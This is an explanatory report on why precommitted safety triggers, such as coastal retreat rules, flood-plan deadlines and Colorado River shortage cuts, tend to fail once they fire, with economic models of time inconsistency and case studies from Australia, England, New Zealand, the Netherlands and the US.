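# Why precommitted safety triggers fail when they fire, and how institutions can protect them

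## What a precommitted trigger is and why it may not hold

A precommitted trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a specific action when an indicator reaches a specific level. For example, a seaside council might resolve to close its coast road and build a replacement inland once the sea has flooded the road five times in any ten years. The councillors make this decision while the road is mostly dry. They do not know when or whether the fifth flood will come, and they would rather not pay for a new road before they need one. The trigger lets them put off building while committing them to act if flooding becomes that frequent.

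Planners write precommitted triggers for coasts and rivers, bank supervisors for lenders short of capital, and the European Union for national budget deficits. Some AI developers also publish them, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an early example. Problems tend to arise when a trigger fires, because its burdens, which were slight at adoption, then fall in full on the people who have to carry it out. Those people can usually think of a reason to treat the current reading as a special case.

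### The six parts of a trigger

A complete trigger settles six things before anyone needs them.

| Part | In the coast-road rule |
|---|---|
| The indicator | How often seawater covers the road |
| The threshold value | Five times in any ten years |
| Who reads it | The regional hydrologist, who publishes the count |
| The action | Close the road and build one inland |
| The deadline | Work starts within two years of the fifth flood |
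| The rule for amending any of these | A two-thirds vote after a public hearing |

The trigger fires when the indicator reaches the threshold, whether or not anyone admits it. Here it fires on the day of the fifth flood, even if the council does not meet until March and nobody puts the matter on the agenda.

A trigger may wait for five floods instead of one because a single large flood on a river, even the largest on record, does not show that the climate has altered the pattern of flooding. Lawrence, Bell and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, a New Zealand guide to designing triggers, and add that only a series of floods, compared with those of earlier years, can show such a change. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018) applies similar reasoning to the coast, with a trigger that depends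 on several floods reaching a set height within a set monitoring period. However, when Lawrence and colleagues tested a river-flood trigger, they judged it more likely to be right than wrong but too unreliable to justify an investment decision by itself. They recommend using several indicators of different types, such as flood counts and insurance premiums. This should give more confidence in the reading, but it also gives anyone who dislikes the result more readings to dispute.

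Lawrence and colleagues want organisations to assign someone beforehand to say when the threshold has been reached. The Dutch have done so for their national flood and freshwater programme. Maven's Notebook, a California water news site, reports in *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* that a "signal group" of experts looks each year for evidence that the plan needs changing, and that there is a full reassessment every six years. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) studied the same programme in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* and concluded that different people need to interpret the technical and political indicators. For example, a hydrologist can report a river's flow but can't settle whether the public still accepts the present level of risk.

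A rule can have all its parts and still never fire. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for any equipment replacement costing more than a certain sum. Its operators and maintenance engineers found the approvals slow, so they ordered the sub-parts separately, keeping each order below that sum. Nobody broke the rule or misreported a figure. The pipes and pumps became more reliable, as the engineers wanted, but the company paid more for them.

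### How planners came to rely on triggers

Triggers gained their current importance in planning through adaptive plans, in which planners take some actions now and tie later ones to triggers because the future is too uncertain to schedule them. In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues proposed that planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and monitor them. Warren Walker and colleagues built on this in 2001 with a method they called adaptive policymaking, which Jan Kwakkel, Walker and others later refined.

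Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) summarize the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners first set objectives and assemble a basic plan, then strengthen it against foreseeable trouble, for example by hedging. Next they choose signposts, the information that will show whether the plan still meets the conditions for its success, and set a critical value, the trigger, for each one. (In the table above, a signpost is the indicator and this narrower "trigger" is the threshold value.) Last, they prepare responses that defend the basic plan, correct it, or take advantage of good news. The most drastic response is to reassess the whole plan, which planners should do when the analysis behind it has clearly lost its validity. This gives planners a legitimate way to abandon a trigger, but a council that wants to escape an expensive one can also try to use it by claiming that the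 analysis is no longer valid.

Adaptive policymaking gave little help with the order in which to take actions, so Haasnoot and colleagues turned to a second method, adaptation pathways. It starts from the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives. For example, a sea wall might work only up to a metre of sea-level rise. That metre is its tipping point, and the date when the sea reaches it, the wall's "sell-by date", depends on how fast the sea rises. The planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. Each line is an action, a terminal marks the point where it stops being adequate, and transfer stations show which other actions are still available.

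The combined method has ten steps. Planners describe the system and define success, look for gaps, collect possible actions and estimate their sell-by dates. They then assemble the actions into pathways and choose a few. In the seventh step they set triggers, and then they write the plan, take the first actions and monitor. Later actions wait until a trigger fires, so if the triggers fail, the plan produces only its first few cheap actions.

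The 2013 paper uses the example of the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. The first estimate was that current policy would be adequate for about 30 years. Later model runs gave about 50 years if the country would accept a water shortage once in ten years; the earlier estimate matched a far stricter standard of one shortage in a hundred years. The level of shortage a government says it will tolerate can therefore shift the date when new action is needed by about 20 years. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep such targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether an action is still working. Vague targets also make it hard to prove that a trigger has fired.

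Most actions need time before they take effect, called lead time, and their triggers must fire at least that far ahead of the harm. Lawrence and colleagues' list of what lead time covers includes consulting residents and Māori communities, design, costing, funding, changes to land-use plans, hearings, buying land, and clearing or building. Adding sand to a beach may take a few years, while moving a settlement away from the shore in stages will probably take a few decades.

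Suppose the coast road becomes useless when the sea has risen 40 centimetres, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and the inland road takes 15 years to plan and build. The trigger must then fire at 25 centimetres or earlier. If the sea rises two centimetres a year, it must fire at 10 or earlier. Either way, the council has to start spending while most people can still drive to work along the shore, and the longer the lead time, the less visible the problem is at that point. The New Zealand guide therefore places a signal ahead of each trigger, an earlier reading at which the council starts talking to people and reviewing the plan.

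After a decade of adaptive pathways studies, planners had many pathways maps but few working triggers. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers and found that 18 identified indicators to monitor and 13 set values to trigger further action, typically for use inside a computer model. It also found that governments had fully implemented few pathways. Part of the reason is technical, since most planning law is designed for fixed plans. The review also points to developers who want quick profits and to the short political cycles of the agencies that give consent. In one planning exercise it describes, understanding the uncertainties better led people to justify a fixed solution over an adaptive one, partly because they did not want to prescribe actions that might be hard to enforce later.

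That reluctance is reasonable. A pathways map shows when to act but doesn't make anyone act. Haasnoot and colleagues said in 2013 that their plans must eventually fit into a political process, which they called a real source of deep uncertainty. They also listed as an advantage that the method helps show how long a decision can wait when political conditions are unsuitable. A council that wants to delay can use the same calculation to justify waiting.

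### Four ways to fail

When a trigger fires and the action does not follow, the people in charge have generally done one of four things.

- Redefinition means changing the indicator, the threshold or the required action so that the trigger no longer fires or demands less. *The council amends its rule from five floods to eight.*
- Delay means accepting that the trigger has fired but postponing the action. *The council agrees that the road must move and asks for another traffic survey first.*
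- Explaining away means keeping the rule as written but arguing that the reading does not count. *The council's engineer blames the fifth flood on a blocked drain.*
- An override is an open decision not to act although the trigger has admittedly fired. *The council counts five floods and votes to keep the road where it is.*

The four overlap, and a council may try several in turn. Some are easier for an outsider to detect than others. An override leaves a recorded vote, but explaining away may leave only a technical memo, and the memo may be correct, since drains do sometimes block. Some redefinitions are also improvements, so a changed threshold proves little unless the outsider knows when and why the council changed it.

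### Time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can abandon its own best plan even when its officials are neither weak nor dishonest. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises when a plan that was best when made is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this, so unless a law forbids it, they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the levees.

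The mathematics takes two periods. Let S be the benefit to society, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and x₁ and x₂ what citizens do in response. Citizens look ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy they expect in period 2. A government that waits until period 2 to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given, and its best choice satisfies

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would also count its effect on what citizens do in period 1:

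(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the benefit a promise produces before it is carried out, by changing how people behave in the meantime. In the flood plain example, the benefit is that people don't build houses there. By period 2 that benefit is in the past, so it no longer enters the government's calculation. Unless the extra term is zero, the government then chooses a different policy from the one it promised.

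The result does not depend on anyone being greedy or short-sighted. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of their Nobel prize, stresses that it does not require a conflict of aims between government and citizens, or an unforeseen shock, either. The paper also credits the two with shifting economists' attention from single policy decisions to the design of institutions that can hold a government to its word.

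The argument applies to triggers as well as to rigid rules, such as a ban on flood relief whatever happens. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, calls a rule "activist" if it sets out in advance different responses to different circumstances, as a trigger does. Suppose a council lets people build on a dune on condition that they leave when the sea comes within 20 metres. Owners who believe this will put up cheap houses that a lorry can move. Owners who doubt it will build in brick, and when the sea arrives, their houses will be too expensive for the council to clear. Doubts about a trigger can therefore prove correct because they make it more expensive to carry out.

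### A worked example

A second mechanism, which economists call present bias, produces the same reversal. People give extra weight to whatever happens immediately, compared with everything later. This is a kind of short-sightedness, whereas Kydland and Prescott say the mechanism they describe is "not due to myopia".

Suppose a decision-maker is running a project that may turn dangerous. Stopping it brings an immediate loss of C = 10. Continuing risks a later harm of H = 100. Once the trigger has fired, the probability of that harm is p = 0.2, so the expected harm is 20. The decision-maker gives later outcomes b = 0.3 times the weight of immediate ones.

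Well before the trigger fires, the cost of stopping and the harm both lie in the future, so the factor of 0.3 applies to each and cancels out. Stopping would prevent a harm of 20 at a cost of 10, so the decision-maker sincerely adopts the trigger. When the trigger fires, the cost of stopping is immediate and counts in full, while the harm is still in the future and counts for 0.3 × 20 = 6. Stopping now looks worse than continuing, even though the facts are exactly the ones the decision-maker planned for. With the same factor and a harm of 20, this reversal happens for any stopping cost between 6 and 20.

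Delaying looks even better than never stopping. Suppose that waiting a year adds 2 to the expected harm and that the decision-maker fully intends to stop next year. Stopping and the added harm are now both in the future, so together they weigh 0.3 × (10 + 2) = 3.6, compared with 10 for stopping now and 6 for never stopping. The comparison comes out the same way a year later, so a decision-maker can keep delaying for a long time while sincerely intending to stop the next year.

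The weight b can reflect an actor's circumstances rather than their psychology. An official who leaves office in two years, or a firm that must raise money this quarter, may rationally give later harm little weight.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described one way to hold a plan in place. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000, and the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price paid is more than $16,000. Above that price, the buyer would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller can now believe the buyer's refusal to go higher, because giving in would leave the buyer worse off than walking away.

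The same device works on the trigger. Add an immediate penalty for override, and carrying on costs 6 plus the penalty. Any penalty above 4 makes stopping the cheaper choice again. Now let rivals' progress raise the cost of stopping to C = 18, since every month of standing still loses more ground. Seen from a distance stopping is still right, 20 against 18. But the penalty must now exceed 12. The cost has risen by less than double and the penalty needed has tripled, so a sanction that looked ample when the institution wrote the rule can fail once competition heats up. (Above C = 20 stopping is a mistake even from a distance, and a very large penalty would force it anyway.)

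Detection matters as much. If outsiders notice an override only half the time, the decision-maker counts only half the penalty, so it must double to above 8 in the first case and above 24 in the second. The decision-maker also discounts a late penalty, just as they discount late harm. Weighed at 0.3, a late penalty would have to exceed about 13 to have the same effect as an immediate penalty of 4. And if the penalty falls only on open overrides, a decision-maker can avoid it by blaming a blocked drain.

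In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster argues that binding oneself requires setting up some causal process in the outside world. A private resolution does not qualify, however firm, because the person who made it can unmake it. The process has to be beyond that person's control at the moment of temptation. Ulysses, for example, wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. He also orders them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. In this report's terms, he has taken away his own power to amend the rule.

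Schelling described a clinic in Denver that offered cocaine users a precommitted trigger. A patient could write a self-incriminating letter and leave it with the clinic. A doctor, for instance, might write to the state medical board, confessing to drug use and asking it to revoke the doctor's licence. The patient then took laboratory tests at random times, and if a test found cocaine, the clinic sent the letter. The laboratory checked the indicator and the clinic carried out the action, so neither step was left to the patient.

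Institutions find this harder to arrange than patients do. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster grew more sceptical of comparing a constitution to Ulysses' ropes. The people who write such rules are often trying to bind others, commonly their successors, who never agreed to be bound. A council that fines itself for keeping the road open can also vote to waive the fine. An individual can hand the letter to a clinic, but Elster observed that a whole society has nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, except where an international body has real powers of enforcement.

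## Coastal retreat and flood defence: Byron Bay, the Thames and New Zealand

Elster's objection has less force for a local council, which has courts and a state government above it. In 1988 Byron Shire, on the north coast of New South Wales, Australia, wrote a trigger into its building consents, where a court could enforce it. Under this policy, which people in Byron call planned retreat, owners had to remove a house if the sea eroded the beach to within a set distance of it. Byron's trigger is one of the few coastal triggers old enough to have fired. Most of the others are newer, and the sea has not yet reached the levels that would set them off.

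### The distances at Byron Shire

The policy grew out of a 1978 state study that found a long-term erosion trend around Byron Bay. Cavanagh, Rollason and colleagues (2020) date its adoption to 1988 in *Coastal Management Program (Stage 1) Scoping Study*, a history and work plan they wrote for the council. The distances below come from a later version of the same controls, Byron Shire Council's *Development Control Plan 2010* (2011). They are measured from the erosion escarpment, the steep face that waves cut into the front of a dune.

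| Precinct | Land | Distance | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At risk from a severe storm now | 20 m | Put no building closer than this, and keep any building removable |
| 2 | Likely to erode within 50 years | 50 m | Remove the building, because its consent has ceased; houses must be relocatable |
| 3 | Likely to erode in 50 to 100 years | 50 m | Remove or demolish the building, because its consent has ceased |

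In Precinct 1, the council would consider only houses that three people with one four-wheel-drive car could take away within 12 hours without mains electricity. A house could have up to three single-storey modules, each weighing no more than five tonnes.

The rule has a clear indicator, threshold and action. It also binds later buyers, because owners in Precincts 2 and 3 had to register the restriction on the title to the land. The other parts are weaker. The council's Works and Services Director decides where the escarpment lies, and answers to the councillors the owners will lobby. Consent ceases at 50 metres and the owner "must then remove that building", but the rule sets no deadline for doing so.

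Another clause banned owners from using rock, concrete or similar materials in works to protect their land. The trigger depended on this ban because a rock wall holds the escarpment in place. The distance to the houses behind it then stops shrinking, and the trigger never fires.

The council won every case that landowners brought over planned retreat between 1989 and 2006, according to a conference paper described in Echonetdaily's *Planned retreat defendable* (2016), a local news report. Owners also built as if they expected the policy to be enforced. By 2011, 16 of the 28 beachfront properties at Belongil, the sandy spit beside the town, had a removable house or extension.

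### The storm of May 2009

The council had already begun to protect the houses it expected to move. In 2001 it gave itself consent for "interim" works at Belongil, and in 2002 it built walls of sand-filled bags at the ends of three streets. Between 23 and 25 May 2009, storm waves on top of high spring tides destroyed most of the wall at Manfred Street. The dune in front of a house owned by a couple named Vaughan lost more than five metres. Their engineers advised them to place rock before that evening's high tide. Their contractor tipped large rocks onto the public road reserve next to the beach, and the council went to court to stop them.

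Justice Pain heard *Byron Shire Council v Vaughan, Vaughan v Byron Shire Council* (2009) in the NSW Land and Environment Court over three days and ruled on the last day, 29 May. The Vaughans argued that the 2001 consent still allowed a wall, and that they could rebuild it if the council would not. The council replied that the storm had changed the situation and that nobody had approved works on public land. A state coastal engineer accepted that rock would probably protect the Vaughans' land, but said it would worsen erosion along the unprotected part of the spit and deprive the public of access to the beach. The Vaughans' own expert agreed that a wall in front of their land alone would leave neighbouring land exposed to further damage. The judge barred the Vaughans from placing rock until further order and declined to order the work they wanted.

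This was a narrow victory for the council, because the order was temporary and neither side had asked the court to decide whether the house should move. The parties settled before a final hearing. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the settlement let the Vaughans rebuild the wall with bags and sand instead of rock.

The council then audited how close the sea had come to the other properties, finishing in May 2011. CoastAdapt's *Byron Shire Council*, a summary by a council officer, reports that 13 structures stood within ten metres of the edge of the escarpment. Of the 28 beachfront properties, nine had retreat conditions on all of their new development and seven had them on an extension or alteration. The other 12 had none, because the rule applied only to new building and their owners had not formally redeveloped since 1988. The escarpment may have come close enough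 to trigger the conditions at five of the nine properties and three of the seven, but as far as the council knew, nobody had moved anything.

So the trigger had probably fired at eight properties, half of those it covered. The council wrote to owners to say how far their buildings were from the escarpment. This was closest to a delay, although nobody announced one. The council did not amend the distances or dispute the measurements at that point, and because the rule set no deadline, it did not have to admit that anyone was late. The 12 exempt properties also made enforcement harder, because an owner who had built a removable house could reasonably ask why it should go while the older house next door stayed.

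### From sandbags to rock

In December 2010 the New South Wales government allowed some kinds of coastal protection works, with consent, regardless of local plans. Byron Shire readopted its ban on rock three months later, but owners and councils now had a way around it.

On 30 October 2014, as Dobney (2014) reported, Byron councillors voted for an "interim" rock wall at Belongil against the advice of the state's environment office. They had just rejected a motion to wait for a full coastal plan. Opponents sought an injunction and lost. In Echonetdaily's *Byron council defeats Belongil rock wall injunction* (2015), a councillor who opposed the wall remarked that the landowners who would benefit had sided with the council in court. The opponents soon dropped the rest of their case because, they said in Echonetdaily's *Belongil rock wall challenge discontinued* (2015), the wall would be finished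 before a court could rule, leaving demolition as the only remedy. In 2015 the council put a rock wall on the beach at Manfred Street, where it had gone to court in 2009 to keep rock off.

Money was part of the reason. In 2016 the council's consultants estimated that retreat at Belongil would cost A$43 million, with landowners bearing 69% of it, or about A$30 million (Echonetdaily, 2016). The consultants conceded that retreat fitted state coastal policy best. *Byron's iconic surfing beaches still under threat* (Lovejoy, 2016) reported that the council's majority was by then trying to replace planned retreat altogether with protection works. But the state's environment office found the draft plan "somewhat preliminary", according to a community representative in Echonetdaily's *Rock wall hits brick wall* (2016), and the open attempt to replace the policy stalled.

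The landowners also had a serious argument. In the 1960s and 1970s the council built an artificial headland with a rock face at Jonson Street, in the middle of town. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, a group of Belongil owners blamed that structure and sued for the cost of protecting their land and for its lost value. The Vaughans' expert had said in 2009 that the headland interrupted the natural supply of sand. If so, the escarpment was advancing partly because of the council's own works, and it is less clear that the owners should carry the whole burden. This is a form of explaining away, and it may well be partly right, but it bears more on who should pay than on whether the sea is close.

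No court ruled on the point. In August 2016 the council settled two long-running cases with Belongil owners, without admissions and at its insurers' expense (Dobney, 2016, *Byron council settles Belongil court cases*). The council can no longer require owners to remove certain existing walls unless they agree, but owners need approval to maintain, upgrade or replace them. A critic writing in Echonetdaily (2016) pointed out that many of those walls were illegal or "interim", and that some had come with a commitment, which the settlement ended, to remove them if the council reaffirmed retreat.

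Since then the courts have both blocked and allowed seawall works. The Fifth Estate's *Private property owners lose epic Byron Bay seawall case* reports that the Land and Environment Court refused to let three owners repair failing walls with 900 tonnes of rock, because the result would restrict public use of the beach. Cavanagh and colleagues record that owners obtained repair consents through court conciliation in December 2018. The Australian Coastal Councils Association's *NSW Land and Environment Court ruling criticised by coastal councils* (August 2026) reports that a ruling elsewhere in the state overturned a council's decision and allowed a new seawall.

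By 2020 more than a kilometre of the Belongil spit had some form of protection. The walls spread partly because waves cut faster into the unprotected sand at the end of each one, creating a need for more walls. They have largely stopped the escarpment there from moving, but the council has never repealed planned retreat. Cavanagh and colleagues found that the old controls would apply until the council adopted new ones, and that no state minister had ever certified a coastal plan for the bay. The council was still working on a plan in July 2024 (Echonetdaily, *Byron's foreshore future*, 2024).

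Retreat has worked nearby at Clarkes Beach. In 2019 erosion reached a holiday park on public land there, and the operator moved six beachfront cabins inland. It managed both the cabins and the site, so nobody lost private land. Even there, temporary sandbags stayed in place past their 90-day limit, because removing them would have damaged an Aboriginal midden that the erosion had exposed, and the operator had to wait for a permit.

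### Why the Thames plan grew stricter

London's flood plan has moved in the opposite direction. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100 in 2012 as an adaptive plan for the tidal river and its defences. The agency checks every five years whether the estuary is changing as projected and reviews the whole plan every ten (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021). Among other things, it monitors sea level, the condition of the flood walls, the extent of intertidal habitat and how often the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that close against high tides, has to shut.

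The first full review led to an updated plan in April 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out the changes.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
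| Time needed to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The Environment Agency brought the upstream date forward because sea-level rise was accelerating and new climate models showed a greater risk of flooding. As the sea rises, the agency has to close the barrier for more and more ordinary high tides. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, which makes the barrier less reliable, as the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open for more of those tides.

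Tightening the plan was easier on the Thames than it would have been at Belongil. The agency had scheduled the review in advance, so nobody had to ask for one in the middle of a dispute. Raising a wall also protects the people behind it, whereas Byron's trigger took away residents' homes. The same review cut its projection of lost intertidal habitat from 1,200 hectares to 598, which is some sign that the agency followed the evidence and did not simply prefer stricter numbers.

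But in 2023 the upstream walls were not due for another 27 years, so present bias gave the agency little reason to resist the cautious option. Byron's councillors also faced only distant costs in 1988. The Thames plan therefore shows that a scheduled review can make a trigger stricter before it fires, but not whether the new dates will hold once the work is due.

That test is getting closer. Owners of the downstream defences have until 2040 to raise or replace them, and if planning takes 10 to 15 years, it has to start between 2025 and 2030. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the whole programme will cost £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because walls are deteriorating faster than expected. Wall owners' legal duties were also unclear enough that the agency gave itself until 2025 to set them out, according to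 its *What needs to be done across the estuary*.

### Counting floods in New Zealand

Byron's consents lapse if the escarpment comes within 50 metres "at any time", so one storm can end a consent. Byron Bay's shoreline retreats by an average of less than ten centimetres a year, but the storm of May 2009 moved the dune in front of the Vaughans' house by more than five metres in three days, equal to at least 50 years of average retreat. Sand can also return. By 2019, when Clarkes Beach was badly eroded, Belongil had some of its widest beaches in recent memory. An owner could reasonably doubt whether the 2009 erosion would last, even though the storm had put the house in danger.

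New Zealand researchers have tried to deal with this by counting floods over several years. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise*, Stephens, Bell and Lawrence showed how to choose a count that leaves enough time to act, and how to work out the chance of reaching it too early or too late.

Suppose a low-lying street can cope until the sea floods it about 15 times in a decade, and that moving the residents takes 20 years. Suppose also that the rising sea triples the number of floods every 20 years. The trigger should then fire 20 years before the limit, in a decade when the council would expect 5 floods. Another 20 years earlier, it would expect only 1.7. If floods arrive independently, the chance of exactly k floods in a decade when m are expected is

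P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

The council can use this to compare possible thresholds.

| Floods needed in the decade | Chance of firing 20 years too early (m = 1.7) | Chance of firing on time (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 88% |
| 5 | 3% | 56% |

If a council waits for five floods in a decade, the number expected when the move has to begin, there is a 44% chance that fewer will occur in that decade and the council will start late. A threshold of three lowers that chance to 12%, but creates a nearly one-in-four chance of starting to move people 20 years too soon. Better statistics can't remove this trade-off, so the council has to decide which mistake would be worse. It could also use two floods as the signal to start talking to residents, with about an even chance that the signal comes 20 years before the move has to start.

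Storms often come in clusters, so these figures understate the chance of false alarms. A trigger that counts floods over any ten-year period, rather than one fixed decade, also has more chances to fire, whether early or on time.

Residents who want to stay can use the same table. After the third flood, they can correctly argue that three floods might easily have come a generation early. If the council published the odds beforehand, it can reply that it accepted that risk when it chose three floods as the trigger. Otherwise, it will have to justify the number just after a flood.

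New Zealand has not yet fully tested any of this. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence expected early signals to appear in ten-year monitoring periods beginning in 2021, and the first of those periods will not end for several years.

### Rivers and fading commitment in the Netherlands

Floods are harder to count where defences are designed to make them rare. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen and colleagues, 2018) draws on the delta programme, the Dutch flood and freshwater programme. One difficulty it identifies is that river flows naturally vary so much that a change in the climate is hard to detect.

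If the yearly chance of a dangerous flood doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of such floods in 30 years rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the most likely number is still zero. A dike manager could watch the river for a whole career without noticing that the danger had doubled. A trigger that waits for the floods themselves would therefore be useless, so planners have to rely partly on climate models, as the Environment Agency did when it brought its dates forward. Models give earlier warning, but people can dispute their assumptions.

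The other difficulty is keeping regional and local authorities committed. They may support an adaptive plan while they are helping to write it, then lose interest once the next big decision is decades away. Meanwhile, a town that keeps a strip of land empty behind a dike, in case the dike has to be widened in 2060, gives up building plots now. Each new council has to accept that loss again for a plan it did not write, and it may have to do so without any evidence from the river that the land will ever be needed.

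## Water cuts on the Colorado River

A new forecast for the Colorado River comes out every month, whereas a Dutch dike manager may wait a whole career for a dangerous flood. The river supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Its upper reservoir, Lake Powell, collects water from the Upper Basin states of Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming. Glen Canyon Dam releases that water through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, which supplies the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada. The Secretary of the Interior, a member of the US cabinet, determines each year how much those three states may take. The Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation runs the dams.

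### A schedule of cuts

In a normal year the Lower Basin may use 7.5 million acre-feet, of which California gets 4.4 million, Arizona 2.8 million and Nevada 0.3 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres, enough to cover an acre one foot deep.) The Secretary could declare a shortage and give them less, but by 2007 no Secretary had done so, and no rule set the lake level that would trigger a shortage declaration. Meanwhile the river's reservoirs had fallen from 94% full in 1999 to 54%.

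The Interior Department adopted a rule in December 2007, after the seven states had agreed on its main points. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2008), its purpose was to tell users when and by how much the government would reduce their deliveries. As the drought continued, the states added a Drought Contingency Plan in 2019, which made the cuts larger, started them at a higher lake level and included California for the first time. Mexico takes cuts under a separate agreement. The combined schedule follows, in thousands of acre-feet a year.

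| Lake Mead's projected level on 1 January | Arizona | Nevada | California | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 feet | 192 | 8 | 0 | 41 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 512 | 21 | 0 | 80 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 592 | 25 | 0 | 104 |
| 1,040 to 1,045 | 640 | 27 | 200 | 146 |
| 1,035 to 1,040 | 640 | 27 | 250 | 154 |
| 1,030 to 1,035 | 640 | 27 | 300 | 162 |
| 1,025 to 1,030 | 640 | 27 | 350 | 171 |
| Below 1,025 | 720 | 30 | 350 | 275 |

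The Bureau makes the projection in its monthly forecast, the 24-Month Study. The August forecast estimates how high the lake will stand on the following 1 January, and that estimate sets the cuts for the next calendar year. California's rights take priority over those of the canal that supplies central Arizona, so California takes no cuts until the projection drops below 1,045 feet.

This trigger was more complete than Byron Shire's. It had a numerical indicator, a named body to read it, and a fixed action with a start date for each level. Its weakness was that the Bureau both read the indicator and controlled the dams that affected it.

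### The first shortage

In August 2021 the Bureau of Reclamation projected that Lake Mead would stand at 1,065.85 feet on 1 January 2022, about nine feet below the 1,075-foot threshold. The government declared the first shortage in the river's history. The Bureau put Arizona's loss at 512,000 acre-feet, or 18% of its yearly share, and Nevada's at 21,000 acre-feet, or 7%.

The trigger fired and the cuts followed on schedule. One reason is that the states already had a smaller cut to get used to. Arizona was giving up 192,000 acre-feet that year under the first step of the 2019 plan, Courthouse News reported. The government could also make the cuts without help from those who lost water. The Bureau only had to send less water through Hoover Dam, which holds back Lake Mead, whereas Byron Shire had to get owners to move their houses.

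### The adjusted reading of 2022

By the spring of 2022 the more urgent problem was upstream, at Lake Powell. If the lake falls below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity, and water can leave only through bypass tubes that engineers don't trust for long use. The Interior Department therefore cut that year's release from 7.48 million acre-feet to 7 million. It also sent extra water down from smaller reservoirs above the lake. According to the Bureau of Reclamation (2022), the two measures together would add about a million acre-feet to Lake Powell by the following April.

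The 480,000 acre-feet held back in Lake Powell would otherwise have flowed into Lake Mead. In August, when the Bureau set the cuts for 2023, it projected that Lake Mead would stand at 1,040.78 feet on 1 January. But it based the cuts on 1,047.61 feet, the level it calculated the lake would have reached with the missing water.

The Interior Department (2022) published both elevations and the cuts based on the higher one. The schedule lists the cuts that the lower one would have required.

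| | Real projection | Adjusted projection |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mead on 1 January 2023 | 1,040.78 feet | 1,047.61 feet |
| Arizona's cut (acre-feet) | 640,000 | 592,000 |
| Nevada's cut | 27,000 | 25,000 |
| California's cut | 200,000 | 0 |
| Mexico's cut | 146,000 | 104,000 |
| Total | 1,013,000 | 721,000 |

The adjustment reduced the total by 292,000 acre-feet, and California received more than two-thirds of the benefit.

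The Bureau called this "operational neutrality" and had explained it before the August reading. A spokesperson told CNN (2022) that the Bureau did not want to penalize the Lower Basin for leaving water upstream to help Lake Powell. If the Bureau had released the 480,000 acre-feet as usual, California would have owed nothing. If the Bureau had used the real reading, its own emergency measure would have caused California's cut, and the Lower Basin would have had good reason to fight the next such measure.

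But the water was not in Lake Mead. Hoover Dam's turbines and outlets depend on the lake's actual level, and so would the people drawing water from it in 2023. The Bureau also treated the water as delivered when it modelled operations for 2024, although nobody could be sure when Lake Powell would have enough to send it. The same agency had moved the water, made the forecast and decided what to count.

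This was a redefinition, because it replaced the lake's projected level with a hypothetical one, much as US regulators in the 1980s let weak savings banks count capital they did not have. It was fairly defensible, since the Bureau announced the method beforehand, showed its calculations and could point to real water behind Glen Canyon Dam. But it kept California's first cut from taking effect in the first year the lake was low enough to require it.

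Tying Lower Basin cuts to the lakes' combined storage would have avoided the problem. Moving water between the lakes changes the level of each but not their combined storage, apart from evaporation and seepage. Under such a rule, holding water in Lake Powell could not have triggered a cut downstream, so the Bureau would have had nothing to adjust. The Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) describes this option, which the department considered but did not adopt.

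### The missed deadline

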